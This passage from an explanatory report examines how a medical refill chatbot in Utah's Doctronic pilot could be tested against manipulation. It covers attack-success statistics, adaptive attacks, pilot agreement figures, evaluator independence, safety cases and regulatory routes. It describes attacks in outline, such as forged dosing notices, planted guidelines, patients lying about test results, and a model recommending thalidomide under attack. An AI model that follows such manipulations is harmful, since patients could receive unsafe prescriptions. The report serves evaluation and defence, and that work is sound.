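Unannounced tests of the live service are better evidence. The identity service and Surescripts would have to accept a few invented patients, and the pharmacies involved would have to agree not to fill their prescriptions. Doctronic's staff should not know which accounts belong to the testers, because they could otherwise give those accounts special treatment. The testers then repeat part of the earlier test and compare the results. Suppose the test copy escalated 90 of 100 attacked conversations. If the live service escalates 85 of 100,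 the difference could easily be chance. If it escalates 70, the two versions or their configurations probably differ.

The safeguards also need retesting after each update. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines, after physicians judged some of its escalations overly cautious. That may be right for honest patients, but a system tuned to escalate less may also escalate fewer attacks. Pavelle hopes to add medicines such as injectable diabetes drugs later, which would bring new doses and dangers. The agreement also provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training.

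A developer can run its saved attacks automatically before each release. Repeating a month of expert attacks after every small edit would be impractical, but people should try new attacks whenever the developer switches models, rewrites the system prompt or changes the escalation rules. If only the formulary changes, the direct tests of the code and a clinician's review of the new drugs may be enough.

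### How many attempts are enough

An attack that never works in testing may still work sometimes. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. With 250 attempts, (1 − *p*)<sup>250</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

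The last column below assumes that the true rate is as high as the test allows and that somebody then makes 50 independent attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | More than 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 45% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A low attack success rate can offer little protection if an attacker can keep trying. An attack with a 4% chance of working per try has a 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup> = 87% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries. Limiting attempts, or raising an alarm after several suspicious ones, can lower the risk more than a modest improvement in the model.

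Small tests can also overstate a danger. GPT-5 recommended thalidomide in all five attacked runs of the *Vulnerability* study. The 95% interval for five successes in five runs is 48% to 100%, so the attack might work every time or only about half the time. (This interval is two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail. By the same convention, 250 attacks with no successes would allow a success rate of up to 1.5% instead of 1.2%.) Either rate would be unacceptable for a drug that causes birth defects, so five runs were enough to establish a serious problem. They would not be enough to show that a later model had halved the rate.

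These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. An average success rate of 4% could mean that every prompt works one time in 25, or that one prompt in 25 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, repeating one randomly chosen prompt 50 times gives a 4% chance of success, while trying 50 different prompts gives about 87%. Testers should therefore report how many different attacks they tried and how often they repeated each one. A test of 250 attempts that repeats five prompts 50 times each provides much less reassurance than the table suggests.

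### Honest patients and fixed prompts

A chatbot's record with real patients provides little evidence of how it handles attacks, and none if nobody attacked it. A developer may still prefer to cite that record because it is large and free.

Even a few attacks would probably go unnoticed. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and half of all attacks succeeded, there would be about a 31% chance that those requests included no successful attack. A successful attack that relied on a good lie might also look like an ordinary renewal in the log.

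Tests with a fixed list of prompts have a different bias. A developer can adjust a filter until it stops everything on the list, and a user who rewords the attack may still get through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks revised to suit each defence broke most of the 12 defences tested, although most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their originally published results. The best defence in the tests by Sakib and colleagues also did much worse once attackers could rewrite the text after seeing the answers.

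In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and can change the attack after each failure. They agree on a limit in advance, such as ten working days or 5,000 messages, because almost any text defence may fail eventually and the effort required is part of the result. They should publish the success rate of their best attack alongside the average. A patient's angry relative will probably resemble the average attacker, but once somebody posts the best attack online, anyone can use it.

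Testing with a fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing two versions of the same product. But a developer that reports only such a test has shown that the chatbot resists those prompts, not that it resists manipulation in general.

### The pilot's figures

According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic reports 97% agreement between its AI and human doctors, and no adverse events. The 97% probably comes from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that when the AI recommended a renewal in that period, the first physician to review it agreed in 91% of cases. In the rest, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Overall, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

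Counting a case as agreement when either of two physicians agrees gives a higher figure than asking one. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed, so any mistakes the first physician missed in the other 91% still count as agreement. The 91% figure is the simpler measure. Fierce Healthcare describes the gap as expected disagreement between reviewers, which is reasonable, because careful doctors differ about whether they need another blood test before a refill.

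Neither figure measures whether the information that the AI gave Doctronic's physicians was true.

Later data, which Doctronic reported to the state, are less favorable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the figures, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests made from January to September, or at most 26%. In the first five months, it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures probably measure different things. The 2,317 may include requests from patients who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug not on the list, while the 72% may cover only cases that reached a clinical decision.

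A low completion rate means that the pilot has produced far less evidence about completed renewals than the number of requests suggests. The evidence may be even weaker because several renewals for one patient are not independent cases, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back for a second or third prescription. The low rate isn't a safety failure, and it may mean that the checks stopped many unsuitable requests.

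Two physicians both disagreed with the AI in 13 of the reviewed renewals, which were flagged for safety concerns. Nonalgorithmic gives no total for the reviewed renewals. If it was 600, the rate would be 2.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.7%. If it was 300, the rate would be 4.3%. The 97% figure leaves about 3% of cases in which neither physician agreed, and the 13 cases might be that 3%. If so, the total would be about 430, and the company and its critics would be describing much the same result. This is only a guess, because the two figures may cover different periods.

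The severity of the 13 cases matters more than the exact percentage. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic gave the state its own analysis of cases where its system and clinicians disagreed. Using a published scale, the company rated the risk in every reported case between none and "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An outside clinician should rate the 13 cases again without seeing the company's ratings.

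"No adverse events" is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 600 completed renewals and perfect reporting, the true rate could still be 0.5%, or one patient in 200. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only those adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who has a bleed may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic. If the company learned of only one adverse event in five, zero reported events over 600 renewals would be compatible with a rate of about 2.5%. Physicians also approved each renewal before the pharmacy received it, so the record can't show how the AI would perform without physician approval.

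None of these figures measures resistance to manipulation. To measure that, Doctronic would have to include conversations containing adversarial prompts among the reviewed cases and report their results separately.

### Who reviews the pilot, and how independent they are

The state has begun to check the company's figures. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are doing this, and there is no official auditor. If they split 600 renewals equally and spent ten minutes on each, every volunteer would need ten hours, which is feasible. Rechecking renewals that only one Doctronic physician had approved would be particularly useful. But clinicians who read finished records can't tell a false answer about a kidney test from a true one, and Doctronic's reviewers have the same problem.

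ABC News reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. Testing a medical chatbot takes both medical and security knowledge. A clinician may notice a dangerous dose but not know how to make the chatbot produce it, while a security specialist may get the chatbot to produce the dose without recognising that it is dangerous.

Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new health pilots on 5 October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). On its *Contact Us* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy invites clinicians from any health profession to join a roster for assessing the clinical safety and public health benefit of AI proposals. The page also allows the office to share companies' applications with independent evaluators. In its invitation, the office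 does not ask for people who know how to attack a language model.

An evaluator's independence depends largely on who pays, who chooses the tests and who decides what to publish. A company can pay for an honest test, as it would for a financial audit, if the fee does not depend on the result and someone else picks the tester. The risk of bias is greater when the tester hopes for more work from the same client. Unpaid reviewers avoid that conflict, but they may have time to check only a sample.

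A company that selects the test prompts can leave out attacks it knows will work, so the testers should choose their own and keep them secret until the developer has frozen the version under test. A company may also influence what is measured. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it and Doctronic had agreed to adjust the scope of data collection, putting core safety measures first and leaving economic and public health outcomes until later. That order is sensible, but a company under evaluation should not be able to veto a measurement that might reflect badly on it.

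Testers also need the right to publish an unfavourable result. The company can reasonably see a draft, correct factual errors and have time to fix a dangerous weakness before publication. If it can also block the report, readers will see only the good results and won't know how many bad ones there were. Registering each test publicly before it begins would help, because readers could then tell if a report was missing.

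Doctronic's chief executives, Pavelle and Oskowitz, both co-wrote the study that produced its 99.2% figure, according to the reference in the signed agreement. Mindgard chose its own tests and published without the company's permission, but it sells security testing and had access only to the public chatbot. The volunteer clinicians seem to be independent of the company, but they are checking medical judgement, not resistance to attack. An outside team with a test copy of the refill system, its own choice of attacks and a guaranteed right to publish would provide evidence that none of these sources can.

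### Putting the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and lists the assumptions.

For Doctronic, the main claim might be that manipulating the chatbot cannot cause the Utah system to issue a dangerous renewal. Part of the argument could look like this:

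- **The system cannot send a changed dose.** The evidence would be the forbidden requests sent straight to the code, an outside review of every route to the pharmacy, and the end-to-end test. The argument assumes that the pharmacy record is correct.
- **The system cannot renew a drug that has become unsafe for the patient.** The evidence would be the escalation rates for dummy patients who lie or whose conversations someone has manipulated. The argument assumes that the system has the relevant medical records, which is the assumption that Jaiswal and colleagues question.
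- **These results apply to the version that patients use.** The evidence would be signed version lists and unannounced tests of the live service. The argument fails if Doctronic releases an update without a retest.

Laying out the argument this way lets a reader see where the evidence is strong and where it is missing. Doctronic could probably support the first claim well if its code works as Pavelle describes. The second claim would be much harder to support, and a long list of safeguards, mostly about doses and forbidden drugs, can distract readers from it.

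The developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, which is a serious weakness of the format. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. A 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer can guard against this by paying a separate team to write the opposing case and to start by testing the assumption most likely to be false. For the refill system, that team should probably start with the patient who says her kidney tests were normal.

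## Who can require proof, and what they now ask for

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses what to leave out, unless someone with power over the product demands particular evidence. Utah can set conditions on its pilots, device regulators can keep a product off the market, attorneys general can sue over false claims, and hospitals can refuse to buy. These bodies mostly ask about medical accuracy, data protection and conventional security. Few ask whether adversarial prompts can make the chatbot produce unsafe output, and hardly any publish the answer.

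### Utah's application process

Utah asks for proof most directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps that a health-care company must go through before it can start a pilot. At the sixth step, the company must give the office a product demonstration or a test environment to red-team. If the product uses generative AI, such as a language model, the company must also supply the list of test cases from its own red-teaming.

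Both requirements are weaker than they look. A company can meet the first with a live demonstration run by its own representative, which gives the office little chance to try its own attacks. The office prefers a test environment for products that consumers use directly or that include generative AI, but doesn't require one. The list of test cases must describe each test and the desired outcome, but the office doesn't ask for the actual results, so a company could list fifty attacks without disclosing that ten of them worked.

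The process also sets no pass mark, no minimum number of attempts and no date for repeating the tests. The office generally accepts "concrete commitments" to add safeguards later, so a company can get an agreement before it has built all of them.

Outside reviewers mostly read documents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives its unpaid clinical volunteers about a week to assess a proposal of 20 to 50 pages. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says new proposals will also undergo "clinical and technical vetting" by outside evaluators the office approves. Technical vetting could include attacks, but the office doesn't define it. The workload may limit what the evaluators can do. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 new proposals. Attacking each one for ten working days would take one tester 400 working days.

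Once a pilot starts, the company sends the office data every month and meets with it to discuss them. The office also expects a public report or announcement every quarter. It must at least give the pilot's current phase, the dates and results behind each change of phase, and a general description of the cases where a human reviewer disagreed with the AI. It must also compare how often that happens with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. None of this covers attacks. The office publishes each company's full proposal with confidential parts removed, and a company could ask it to remove the red-team cases, which would be reasonable for the exact prompts but not for the success rates.

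The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the office to audit each pilot regularly and lets it end a company's agreement at any time and for any reason. However, the Act doesn't specify how often the audits must happen. It uses the definition of an audit in Utah's public-records law, which is a systematic examination of records or of a programme's procedures and operations, so an auditor could meet it without sending the chatbot any hostile messages.

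### What the Doctronic agreement requires

Doctronic probably went through a lighter process than the current one. The proposal attached to its 2025 agreement is ten pages long, half the minimum the office now suggests, and the agreement doesn't mention any red-teaming by the state.

The agreement's cybersecurity section requires Doctronic to update its security framework regularly to address "emerging threats and vulnerabilities", which on a generous reading could include prompt injection. But the agreement does not explicitly require Doctronic to red-team the refill system, retest it after an update or tell the state about a weakness that someone reports. Doctronic must tell the state about user complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of, but Mindgard's report was neither a user complaint nor a report of harm to a patient.

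The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could demand all of this now. The agreement it published requires Doctronic to follow "any other safeguards prescribed by the Office" and to include in its monthly reports any other relevant information the office requests. This wording seems to let the office order an outside red-team test of the refill system without negotiating a new contract. The office could not order one for the public chatbot, which the agreement doesn't cover.

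The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has already used its power to change the pilot, removing two drugs from the formulary and changing the rule for ending the first phase of review. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total. It now has to complete 250 in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must also approve the change of phase. Published accounts of the rule disagree because the number of prescriptions required has changed.

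The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025. It allowed one extension, while state law now allows two. In November, Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, which suggests that the pilot has continued. The office could use any extension to add a duty to test and retest.

Utah's published terms are stricter for two newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients, run by Nolla Health and the physical-therapy company Expect Fitness. Both companies must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system then loses its autonomy, and physicians review every case. Technical auditing firms and academic health organisations also "stress-test system guardrails to independently verify developer claims".

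That promise is the closest thing to verification in what Utah has published. But the office doesn't say who the testers are, whether they use adversarial prompts, how often they test or whether anyone will see the results. The promise applies to a system that prescribes acne cream, and the office hasn't publicly extended it to one whose formulary has included blood thinners. The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic, which may include such tests, but the state hasn't confirmed that it does.

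Legion Health's psychiatric refill pilot shows why adversarial tests would be useful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the system to hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The system's early decisions must also match physicians' judgment in nearly all cases. That agreement rate doesn't show whether a patient who wants her tablets could get the chatbot to disregard her symptoms.

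### The critics, and the case for a supervised pilot

Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, backed the medical board's call to suspend the Doctronic pilot. It wrote to the Utah office on 13 May that there was little independent evidence that AI renewal systems were safe in real prescribing. It objected that companies had relied on simulations, preprints by their own staff and comparisons from quite different settings. It also doubted that physician review would remain meaningful, because busy professionals may come under pressure to approve an AI's recommendations quickly.

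Public Citizen wants medical boards to require records of what information a system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. These records would help investigators trace a manipulated renewal if they include the whole conversation and any stored notes.

In their letter of 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) and its Utah chapter urged the medical board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independently validated evidence shows that these are safe, effective and fair. They did not ask for a suspension. They argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers is not enough by itself, and that an evaluation should also look for missed problems, medication errors and refills the system wrongly refused.

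Neither letter mentions adversarial prompts, and a study of honest patients could meet the college's conditions without testing resistance to them.

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone, TechTarget reports. A March analysis in the same journal, *JAMA Health Forum*, credited the state with meaningful guardrails but called for independent evaluation and public reporting, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Mello is also on the state's list of health-care AI advisers, so the office hears from critics. The office has since answered part of the objection about accountability by stating that companies must carry malpractice insurance for AI-related harm or insure themselves, and that they may not broadly disclaim liability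 in their terms of service.

Utah defends the pilots on the grounds that regulators need evidence before they can write good rules. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), Boyd, the office's director, described getting stuck as a danger for regulators. The office says it starts with narrow tasks, demands more evidence as the possible harm increases and keeps the power to stop a pilot. If Utah had refused the application, Doctronic's public chatbot would still be talking to patients, but the state would have no monthly reports, no right to audit and no agreement to cancel.

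That is a good argument for testing ordinary performance. Reviewing real refills under supervision reveals errors that a laboratory study might miss, and patients who struggle to see a doctor may benefit in the meantime. It is a weaker argument for delaying tests of resistance to manipulation. Testing a copy of the system before launch would show whether a forged notice can change a refill decision, without involving live patients. Utah could therefore address this criticism without stopping the pilot.

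Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that Utah should have asked for data on refills before the system went live. "Mostly they're accepting the company's word on good faith," he said, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The office has since arranged to check the company's figures. His description still seems accurate for adversarial prompts, since the state has not published its own test or required one from Doctronic.

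### The US Food and Drug Administration

Under US law, a chatbot counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent largely from how the company describes and advertises the product. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided, among other conditions, that they can check the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. A chatbot that only explains what lisinopril does may fall outside the FDA's authority, but one that decides whether a patient should stay on it is much more likely to count as a device.

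Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Public Citizen cites legal scholars who think autonomous prescribing systems are probably medical devices. The FDA's main cybersecurity law applies when a company asks to market a device, so a company that never asks doesn't submit the evidence the law requires.

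That law is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The application must include a list of the product's software components and a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after launch, with procedures for coordinated disclosure. The company must also supply updates and maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security. The section doesn't mention AI or prompts, but it is probably broad enough to cover them, because a message that makes a device recommend the wrong drug exploits a weakness in its software.

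The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* asks manufacturers to analyse the threats to a device and submit reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into it. The reports should describe the testers' independence and expertise, and the scope, length, methods and findings of the tests. A January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists threats specific to AI, including inputs crafted to produce a wrong result. Neither document is binding or sets a maximum attack success rate.

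The manufacturer usually runs or commissions these tests. FDA staff review the reports and can ask for more evidence before deciding. The agency publishes summaries of many decisions, but these seldom describe security tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

The FDA does not appear to have required any of this for the Utah pilot. In July, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene, and that an FDA spokesperson said it had not authorised any AI chatbots. This is a news agency's account of the FDA's attitude, not a formal ruling that Doctronic's system falls outside the law, so the agency could change its mind.

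Utah says its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority, and the FDA has left the pilot to Utah. As a result, neither has publicly required Doctronic to prove that its refill system resists manipulation.

Federal policy could also make it harder for states to demand such proof. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, discusses a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to look for state AI measures that conflict with a uniform national policy. The firm thinks the pilot may suit the order's support for innovation, but that the pilot's reporting duties and other conditions could draw scrutiny.

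### The European Union

The EU requires outside review of more medical software. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer can't certify it alone. A notified body, usually a private company approved by a national authority, reviews the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider information security and protect devices against unauthorised access. As in the United States, a company can try to avoid these rules by describing its chatbot as a source of general information.

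Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will also require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers will have to take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's review.

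Someone who plants a false guideline in a hospital's library is clearly an unauthorised third party. A patient who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account may not be, because the company has authorised her to use it. The article's wording on inputs designed to cause mistakes would probably cover her messages anyway, though that is arguable. The article also sets no success rate or number of attempts, so technical standards will have to supply that detail.

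The duty does not apply to medical devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 August 2028 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The European Commission had also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, which would mean Article 15 no longer applied to them directly.

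If the duty takes effect in its original form, a notified body that finds the developer's tests unsatisfactory must carry out its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, although a small company that rents its model may be unable to provide that. The public will see much less, because EU rules require a published summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, which would leave out most chatbots.

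One European duty to carry out adversarial testing is already in force. Since August 2025, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them against attacks and document the results. The tests must address "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to society, so a model that accepts a forged dosing notice could still pass. The duty also doesn't cover medical products that other companies build with these models.

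### The United Kingdom

England's National Health Service has two mandatory clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that deploys the product. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a log of the ways the product could harm patients and write a safety case.

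The two standards sensibly divide the work between the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the product. A manufacturer can test whether its note-writing tool follows instructions planted in a referral letter, but only the hospital knows who can add letters to its records and whether a doctor reads each note. However, the standards predate modern chatbots and don't explicitly require tests with adversarial prompts. A good safety officer would still put manipulation in the hazard log, but a less careful one could cover only wrong answers in general. Manufacturers share their safety case with the deploying organisation, but neither has to publish the results. A chatbot that patients find for themselves, outside the NHS, may never go through this process.

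The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, also regulates medical devices. Under the current rules in Great Britain, much medical software falls into the lowest-risk class, and its manufacturer can declare compliance without outside review. The agency has been using a programme called the AI Airlock, in which selected companies test their products alongside regulators, to work out how to regulate AI. One of the first products tested was a language-model tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. The programme helps the agency decide what evidence to ask for, but taking part doesn't certify a product. The agency also set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

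A British government code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, names indirect prompt injection as a risk and calls for security testing before release. The code is voluntary, so a hospital that wants a developer to follow it has to write it into the contract.

### False claims

Consumer law can apply to companies that avoid medical-device rules. In the United States, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement nationally and expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, the detector was 53% accurate on ordinary text in independent testing.

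The law also covers figures that are accurate but mislead people about what they measure. Doctronic's 99.2% figure comes from treatment plans for urgent-care patients. When the pilot began, Utah Department of Commerce spokesperson Melanie Hall told Axios that the company's data showed more than 99% agreement on "prescription recommendations". Readers would naturally assume this referred to refills, which the study did not test. The mistake was the state's, but it shows how easily officials can broaden a company's claim when they repeat it. As a useful precaution, Utah bars Doctronic from mentioning its agreement with the state in advertising without the office's written approval.

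In September 2024, Texas settled an early case over accuracy claims for medical AI. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures, and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

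The settlement did not establish the tool's true error rate or require a test against deliberate attacks. But the duty it imposed to explain figures would be just as useful for security claims. If a company advertised that its chatbot blocked 99% of attacks, a buyer would need to know which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they made and whether they adapted their methods.

In much larger cases, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

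Those suits mainly concern how ChatGPT responded to its users, not deliberate attempts to break it. They could still produce evidence about its safeguards, because each side can demand the other's internal documents. Some test results might then become public through court filings, although companies often ask judges to seal them, and a case could settle first.

Consumer law usually works only after a product is on sale. It also gives a cautious company a reason to make only vague claims, which are harder to challenge.

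### Hospitals as buyers

A hospital doesn't have to wait for a regulator. It can refuse to buy a chatbot until it has seen the evidence it wants, and it can make the seller keep providing it. A contract should include:

- a test copy, with permission to attack it or hire someone else to do so
- the seller's own red-team results, including failures and the number of attempts
- notice before the model, system prompt or filters change, and a retest after any major change
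- prompt warning of weaknesses that other customers or researchers report
- the right to share results with regulators and other hospitals
- the right to switch off a feature, or end the contract, if the seller doesn't fix a serious weakness.

The rule on changes is easy to overlook. According to TechTarget, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after a customer has accepted it, and the new version doesn't get the scrutiny the original did. A note-writing assistant might later be able to order tests. An adversarial prompt that once produced only a bad note could then make the assistant order a test.

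Large hospital groups can probably negotiate these terms, but a small clinic may have to accept the seller's standard contract. Some contracts also forbid customers from publishing test results, so several hospitals may each pay to find the same weakness. Hospitals could reduce the cost by sharing one independent test, as long as they run the same version of the chatbot with similar settings. These measures don't help people who use Doctronic's website directly, because no hospital has negotiated for them.

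The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 20,000 US health-care organisations, could spread such requirements widely. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance recommends formal oversight, data protection, checks for risk and bias, staff training, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. It also advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested their products.

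The guidance is voluntary and sets no test for adversarial prompts. Hospitals can follow it by having a committee, a policy and a monitoring plan, without trying to manipulate the chatbot. The coalition also offers a model card, a standard form for describing a product's purpose, testing and known limits. Completed cards make products easier to compare, but the information comes from the developer. The Joint Commission could make a bigger difference by requiring hospitals to have recent results from independent attack tests for any chatbot that can write to records or order treatment.

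### What each route checks

| Route | What it verifies | What it takes on the developer's word | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah application process | What the office finds in a demonstration or test environment; reviewers' opinions of the proposal | Results of the company's own red-teaming; promised future safeguards | Agreement, redacted proposal and quarterly reports |
| Doctronic's Utah agreement | Physicians' agreement with the AI; reported data, once outside checks are complete | Resistance to adversarial prompts; separation from the public chatbot | Agreement and selected pilot data |
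| Utah's diagnosis and treatment pilots | Guardrails, through outside stress tests whose methods are unknown | Anything those tests leave out | Agreements; no promise to publish the stress tests |
| FDA device review | Security plans and test reports that the company submits | That the tests were thorough and the reports complete, unless reviewers ask for more | Decision summaries, with little about security tests |
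| EU device certification | Quality system and technical documents; from 2028, possibly resistance to manipulation | Much of the testing, unless the notified body repeats it | Usually no test results |
| NHS safety standards | That the manufacturer and the NHS organisation have assessed risks to patients | Attack tests, unless the safety officers ask for them | Usually nothing |
| Consumer protection law | Specific claims that an authority challenges | Every claim that nobody challenges | Complaints, settlements and some court evidence |
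| Hospital contract | Whatever the hospital negotiates the right to test | Everything else, including later changes if the contract omits them | Usually nothing |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Nothing directly, because it is voluntary advice | The contents of model cards and vendors' answers | The guidance itself |
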